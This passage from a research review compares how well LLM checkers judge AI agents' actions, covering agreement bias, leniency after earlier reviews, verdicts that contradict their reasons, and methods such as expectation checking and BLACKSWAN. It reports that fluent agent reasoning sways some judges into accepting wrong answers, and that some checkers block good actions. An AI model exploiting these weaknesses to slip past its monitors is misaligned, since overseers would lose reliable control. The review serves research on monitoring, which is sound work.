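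This suggests that a checker should be asked directly whether something else could explain the past results. It isn't clear how much this would help, because all of Okumura's scenarios had weak evidence. A model that raised confounding about everything, including a well-run randomized trial, would have scored 100%. As a checker, that model would block good actions, much as Opus did on Causal-ToolBench. A fair test would include both sound and unsound evidence and count how often the checker blocked good actions.

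The academic prompt also more or less instructed models to show the caution that Okumura was measuring, so the gap between the first two columns partly reflects models following instructions. Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, but Okumura checked 50 of them and agreed with its grades on 90%.

### Persuasive reasoning from the agent

Past records are only one kind of misleading input. A checker may also see the agent's explanation of why an action is right, and a fluent explanation can be wrong. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with answers instead of actions. Judges marked 500 answers to factual questions as right or wrong, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning that had led to it. Qwen3-8B had written the answers, and only 23.2% of them were correct. Converted from shares of all answers, the error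 rates were:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only → with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Showing a checker the agent's reasoning can make it much more lenient or much stricter, depending on the checker. The two small judges became far more lenient, while DeepSeek and Sonnet became stricter. Sonnet's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, perhaps because the reasoning showed how unsure the weak model had been, but Sonnet also rejected nearly half of the correct answers.

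When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more of the wrong answers after seeing the reasoning. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into some of the reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false statements had a larger effect. The judges seem to respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads as well as to whether it is true.

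A product can limit this effect by showing its checker only the user's messages and the agent's commands. But the agent's explanations, which this hides, sometimes contain a fact the checker needs, such as where a backup is. It would be better to pass on that fact and have the checker confirm it from another source, especially if the agent might be writing to persuade.

### Leniency after earlier reviews

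A checker that stays in one long conversation also has its own past work in its context. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open models look for errors in step-by-step math solutions. Before some tests, they added a finished exchange in which the model had reviewed a different solution and then been asked to repair it. The solution under review and the instructions stayed the same.

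| Model | Correct solutions flagged, without → with the earlier exchange | Faulty solutions missed, without → with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 9.2% → 9.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 9.9% → 11.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 3.1% → 4.3% |

All three models became more lenient, and the effect held for all five wordings of the instructions. An unrelated exchange of the same length did not cause it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri detected no improvement in the models' ability to tell correct solutions from faulty ones, so the change looks like a lower threshold for accepting solutions.

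Ministral flagged 4 to 6 percentage points fewer correct solutions after an exchange in which it had found and fixed a fault than after an ordinary exchange. The other two models showed no consistent difference.

Here the leniency was mostly useful, because the models had been flagging too much. Ministral was wrong in 41 of the 50 false alarms that one of the researchers checked by hand. But its misses also rose, from 3.1% to 4.3%, though nobody had asked it to be more lenient. An action checker with few false alarms and harmful misses would have less to gain.

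Reasoning made the two Qwen models much better reviewers but didn't remove the effect of the earlier exchange. With reasoning on, they flagged about 6% of the correct solutions, and the earlier exchange reduced these false alarms by nearly a fifth.

The effect may not be general. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two Gemma models because changes in wording barely affected them, and one of those models became slightly stricter after the earlier exchange. The researchers did not test any leading commercial models or check any agent's actions. Still, starting each check in a fresh conversation would avoid the problem. The main drawback is that the checker would have to be given any useful history separately.

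### Verdicts that contradict their reasons

A checker can also read the evidence correctly and still give the wrong verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in models that moderate text. They call it under-enforcement when the written reasoning identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement when the reasoning finds nothing wrong but the verdict is "unsafe". A model they trained in the ordinary way to reason before giving its verdict made both mistakes.

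They reduced these mistakes in two steps. They first kept only training examples in which the reasoning applied the written policy and the verdict followed from it. They then trained the model to preserve the link between the internal activity that produces its reasoning and the activity that produces its verdict. The second step raised their larger model's average F1 score only from 81.1 to 81.6 on users' requests, and from 80.8 to 81.7 on replies. Either contradictions cause a small share of the model's errors, or the method fixes few of the contradictions.

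A verdict can follow from the model's reasons and still be wrong if the model misread the message. Another training method produced verdicts that followed from their reasons slightly more often, but its F1 score on requests was about a point lower.

Wang, Chu and colleagues tested only text and used language models to judge whether each verdict followed from its reasons. But Codex's checker did something similar when it approved agents' actions that it had rated as poorly authorised.

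Sonnet's errors on Causal-ToolBench would be easier to diagnose if it recorded the relevant facts separately before giving its verdict. It could fill in one field for whether a two-headed arrow joins the action and the outcome, and another for the lower confidence bound. If the fields were right but the verdict was wrong, the error would be in how Sonnet got from the fields to the verdict, and code could do that step instead. If the fields were wrong, Sonnet would have misread its input, and code that used those fields would repeat the mistake.

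## Do checkers catch actions that achieve nothing?

An ineffective action gives a checker few signs of a problem, because no rule about deletion or consent applies and the command may be valid. The checker has to predict beforehand that nothing useful will change, or notice afterwards that a change is missing. Language models do neither reliably without help, and when they judge from screenshots, most of their errors are false approvals. Reasoning before the verdict helps somewhat, but stating the right result first and then looking for it seems to help more.

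*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) lists typical actions that achieve nothing: repeating a check after its result is known, retrying a failed command without changing anything, acting on the wrong path, and running a test that doesn't cover the requirement. Ordinary code could catch some exact repeats by comparing each command with the history. But rerunning a test after an edit is sensible, so even for exact repeats the checker has to account for what changed between runs.

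### Early tests on plans

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate call to GPT-4 checked it. If the checker rejected the plan, GPT-4 tried again with the criticism in view, for up to 15 rounds. The checker accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans, which either included an action that couldn't be carried out or ended in the wrong arrangement. The loop solved 55 of 100 problems, compared with 40 for a single unchecked attempt. It solved 88 when a conventional program that checks plans exactly replaced GPT-4 as the checker.

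The 84% miss rate probably overstates the checker's chance of missing any single invalid plan, because the study scored only the last plan for each problem and the loop stopped as soon as the checker approved one. If a checker missed only 18.6% of invalid plans, its errors were independent, and the planner never found a valid plan, the checker would have a 0.814^15, or about 5%, chance of rejecting all 15 attempts. The study would then record a wrong approval for about 95% of such problems.

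The figure of 18.6% comes from a follow-up by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They had GPT-4 judge larger sets of proposed solutions:

| Problem | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |
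| Graph coloring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Game of 24 (arithmetic) | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |

(The published accuracy for Blocksworld, 359 of 500, implies 141 errors instead of 88, so at least one of the Blocksworld figures is wrong.)

GPT-4 rejected nearly everything in two of the four rows, so the early evidence doesn't show that language models always approve too readily. In graph coloring, where linked points must have different colors, the loop solved 2% of problems, compared with 16% for a single attempt, because the checker kept rejecting correct answers. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 was a fairly balanced checker, but it rejected almost everything when the names were disguised, even though this doesn't change the puzzle.

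Newer models are much better at checking plans. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. The largest Qwen3.5 model, with reasoning, got 93.1% of plan-validation questions right. Models were better at working out whether an action can run and what it will change when they were larger and when they wrote out their reasoning.

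Neither did much to improve the ability to tell what can still be reached from a given state. The same Qwen model answered only 56.9% of questions about reachable states correctly. Those questions were open-ended, and a checker's yes-or-no question is easier. Across models, accuracy rose from 29% to 75% when the questions were put in yes-or-no form, though guessing would score about 50%. This weakness is consistent with the OSWorld-Pro results, in which more reasoning effort made two of three models worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible. A checker may thus detect that an action can't run but miss that the agent has reached a dead end.

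Still, blocking actions that can't run would be useful. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that such actions were the most frequent failure in four models, and that agents often didn't inspect the state first, even when they could. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) uses a one-word checker with an adjustable threshold to block these actions.

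### Agreement bias

Judging an agent's work from screenshots is harder than judging a formal plan, because nobody has written down exactly what counts as success. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave checkers about 1,300 finished runs of web tasks from VisualWebArena and desktop tasks from OSWorld. All 14 model configurations they compared were too lenient, a tendency they call agreement bias.

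In one typical task, the user wants the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searches for the product, clicks the first result and adds it to the cart. It never sorts by price or checks out, but the checker approves the run and writes a justification. Every step worked, so a checker can find the problem only by comparing the run with what the agent should have done.

The remedy is to have the model first describe what a successful run would involve, when it has seen only the task and the opening screenshot. It then receives the full run and judges it using that description. Because the model writes the description before it sees the run, the agent's behaviour can't influence the description.

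These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, as error rates:

| Method | VisualWebArena: failed runs accepted / successful runs rejected | OSWorld: failed runs accepted / successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 56% / 9% | 40% / 3% |
| Written reasoning | 53% / 10% | 37% / 3% |
| Thinking mode | 45% / 10% | 27% / 5% |
| Two steps | 29% / 16% | 19% / 8% |
| Two steps and thinking mode | 30% / 14% | 14% / 9% |

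Asking for written reasoning lowered the miss rate by only 3 points on each set. The model's built-in thinking mode helped more, but the two-step method without that mode worked better still. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts barely helped because the model tended to repeat the same mistake.

The two-step checker also rejected more successful runs, so it may partly be stricter rather than better at judging. As a rough estimate, if the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, making the ordinary reasoned checker strict enough to reject 8% of successful OSWorld runs would have cut its misses to about 21%, close to the two-step checker's 19%. On VisualWebArena, the same adjustment would have left misses at about 42%, well above the two-step checker's 29%. The improvement in judgement is therefore clearer on the web tasks. It is also fairly clear for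 GPT-5, whose misses across both sets fell from 22% to 13% while its wrong rejections rose only from 14% to 15%.

Some of the extra rejections were arguably correct. The benchmark's scripts pass an agent that buys the first result if it happens to be the cheapest, but the two-step checker may reject the run because the agent never confirmed the price.

Andrade and colleagues also let the checker supervise agents as they worked, so that an agent could backtrack after criticism. On VisualWebArena, the success rate was 45% without a checker, 46% with an ordinary one and 54% with the two-step one. On OSWorld, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. Supervision by the two-step checker raised token use on VisualWebArena to 2.2 times that of the agent alone. The method depends on the agent being able to backtrack, so it works much better for a wrong search than for a sent email.

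### Training a checker on mistakes

A checker may also approve useless actions because it has seen few examples of them. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with VeGAS, a system for agents that do simulated household tasks. At each step, the agent proposes 16 candidate actions. A checker reasons about each one five times, answering yes or no each time, and the agent takes the action with the highest share of "yes" answers.

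Records of household tasks usually contain only successes, so they had to create the failures:

1. They collected several thousand successful runs for each of two benchmarks, LangR and EB-ALFRED.
2. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a reason for every action in them.
3. o3 then wrote a failed version of each run with a realistic mistake, such as fetching the wrong object, putting it in the wrong place, or trying to use a microwave without opening it.
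4. o3 labelled every action in both versions as correct or incorrect, with an explanation.
5. They trained the checker on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions.

In one example, the agent has to find a tennis racket and turn on a lamp. In the successful run, it searches for the racket first, while in the failed version it tries to pick up the racket before finding it.

| Test and model | Success without a checker | Untrained checker | Trained checker |
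|---|---|---|---|
| LangR, Qwen 3B | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| EB-ALFRED, Qwen 3B | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| EB-ALFRED, Gemma 4B | 48% | 48% | 51% |

The untrained checker achieved nothing, even though it started from the same model as the trained one. Training taught the checker to recognise some ineffective actions. For example, when a user wanted a book moved to "the large comfortable lounging spot", the agent proposed to look for an armchair. The trained checker rejected this because the phrase meant the sofa, so the action would run successfully but wouldn't advance the goal.

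The gains varied by type of task. Success rose from 64% to 82% on LangR tasks that involve rearranging several things, but fell from 48% to 41% with Qwen on EB-ALFRED tasks that depend on an object's appearance. EB-ALFRED has only 300 tasks, so the overall gains of 3 and 5 points there are less certain than the gain on LangR.

The trained 3-billion-parameter checker also raised the success rate of a 72-billion-parameter agent from 30% to 38%. When the training data came from a teacher model much smaller than o3, the success rate on LangR was still 69%.

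VeGAS doesn't test blocking, however. The agent always takes the best of its 16 candidates, even if the checker rates them all poorly, so the results give no miss rate or false-block rate. Singhi and colleagues also didn't train a checker to answer in one word, so the gain may not require reasoning. A checker that wasn't given the camera image did just as well on LangR. It apparently relied on the agent's description of the scene, which is a weakness if that description is wrong.

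### Comparing the expected result with the actual one

Once an action has run, the checker no longer needs to predict its effect, but it still needs the right evidence, because a tool's success message often means only that the action was carried out. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes software that makes this distinction explicit. A success mark confirms that the system delivered a click as asked, and the model has to judge from a new screenshot whether it had the intended effect.

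*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had to turn on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu computer. The agent's screenshots didn't show whether it had succeeded. The checker found a notification still on the desktop, queried the system settings with shell commands and confirmed that the task had failed.

Checkers also do better on average when they inspect the system directly. Sun and colleagues built a checker that inspects the application and can abstain. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, it accepted 7.7% of failed runs, while a model used as an ordinary judge accepted 15.4%. It also accepted more of the successful runs (87.9% against 69.7%), even with abstentions counted as rejections, so it wasn't merely stricter.

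These checkers decide after the run what to look for. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans up to five actions at once and writes down in advance the expected result of each action that should change something. After each of these actions, a checker compares the expectation with what happened. If they match, the next action runs; otherwise, the software discards the remaining actions and the agent makes a new plan. Actions that only gather information need no expectation, because the agent can't know what it will find.

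In one test, a simulated robot planned to pick up a pear, go to the sofa and put the pear down. It predicted that it would be holding a pear after the first action, but the next image showed that it had picked up nothing. With the check, the robot stopped and replanned, but without it, the robot went to the sofa and tried to put down a pear it didn't have.

Zhu and colleagues tested the checker on 300 pairs of expectations and images. In the 232 easy cases, the action had failed and changed nothing, and the checker was right in 202 (87%). In the 68 hard cases, the action had changed something, and the checker had to decide whether it was the expected change. It was right in 44 of these (65%), though with so few cases the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 53% to 75%. The method is fairly good at spotting actions that do nothing, but much less reliable when an action does the wrong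 thing. The checker was a small model with its reasoning turned off, so a stronger one might do better.

Actions that achieved nothing were much easier to catch when the environment described each result in words. A simple comparison of sentence meanings then matched people's labels almost every time.

Checking expectations mainly saved tokens. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, agents that looked at the result of every action before choosing the next scored 88.8 on average. Agents that ran batches of actions without checks scored 83.6. Those that ran batches and checked expectations scored 88.6, nearly matching the first group with about a third fewer tokens.

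An action can also match the agent's expectation without doing what the user asked. An agent that goes to the armchair and expects to arrive there will pass the check, even if the user meant the sofa. The comparison also comes after the action, so it can't undo any damage.

### Refusing an action that may miss its target

Althoubi takes the opposite approach for changes to code files. The software refuses an edit if it can't establish beforehand where the edit will land. It searches for the code the edit is supposed to replace, and allows the edit if it finds a single exact match, or a match that is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next-best one.

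When a file had shifted by one line, edits that gave only line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the old code and required an exact match never landed in the wrong place, because they failed to apply when the quoted code wasn't there. With the guard, one of 8,320 trials ended in an undetected wrong edit.

The guard also caused more refusals. When a file's text had shifted or its indentation had changed, the guard applied 51% of single edits correctly. A looser matching method applied 98% correctly but silently put about 2% in the wrong place. A refused edit doesn't advance the task either, but the agent receives an error and can try again.

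Althoubi's guard, which can refuse an action before it runs, is better when a wrong action would leave hidden damage. Expectation checking, which compares results afterwards, is good enough for a failed grasp or a click that does nothing. Neither can detect whether a correctly executed action was worth taking, so the guard would approve a pointless edit as long as it was made in the right place.

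### Reasoning, training or a stated expectation

BLACKSWAN, the system built by Oh and colleagues, combines a stated expectation with a check before the action. The model first states what the action should achieve. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and only then looks for evidence, using commands that change nothing. For the dinner bill, one suspicion might be that a guest had cancelled, which the agent could test by searching the user's messages. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent must revise the action.

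They tested it on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across nine simulated apps. The figures are the shares of the harder tasks that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed:

| Method | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode on |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 48.0% | 58.4% |
| Look for evidence that the action is right (ACCORD) | 55.0% | 63.5% |
| BLACKSWAN | 81.5% | 84.7% |

(The ACCORD figures come from a reconstruction by Oh and colleagues. ACCORD's own developers reported 69.8%.)

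Thinking mode added about 10 points without a check but only 3 with BLACKSWAN, while BLACKSWAN added over 30 points with thinking mode off. These results suggest that what a checker reasons about and whether it then looks for evidence matter more than how long it reasons. They don't support one-word verdicts, because the model still wrote out its expectation and suspicions.

A further test varied the procedure with thinking mode off. When the model was asked how the action could be wrong, 81.6% of tasks were completed if it wrote down its suspicions before the search, and 72.7% if it did not write them down. When it was asked instead what had to be true for the action to be right, the figures were 76.0% with the conditions written down and 72.6% without. Writing a list in advance therefore helped with both questions, but it helped more when the list was of possible errors.

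The most common failure was that the agent never made a required change. A checker that reviews proposed actions can't block a missing one, but it can stop the agent from declaring the task finished. BLACKSWAN rejected the final action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. That is much better than ACCORD, which rejected it in 1.8% and 4.1% respectively, but BLACKSWAN still let the agent finish in about four out of five failed tasks.

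BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it reviewed. On three of the four models tested, it cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as an unchecked agent with thinking mode on. The benefit was smaller for a stronger agent. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 77.5% of the harder tasks without a check and 83.5% with one.

A stated expectation looks like the best starting point for catching ineffective actions, if the checker can inspect the system to see whether the expectation holds. This approach needs no training data and worked with several general-purpose models. Training on failures makes more sense for a small checker that handles similar tasks repeatedly, as in VeGAS. Longer reasoning is the easiest change to make, but it can't reveal whether "Do Not Disturb" is on.
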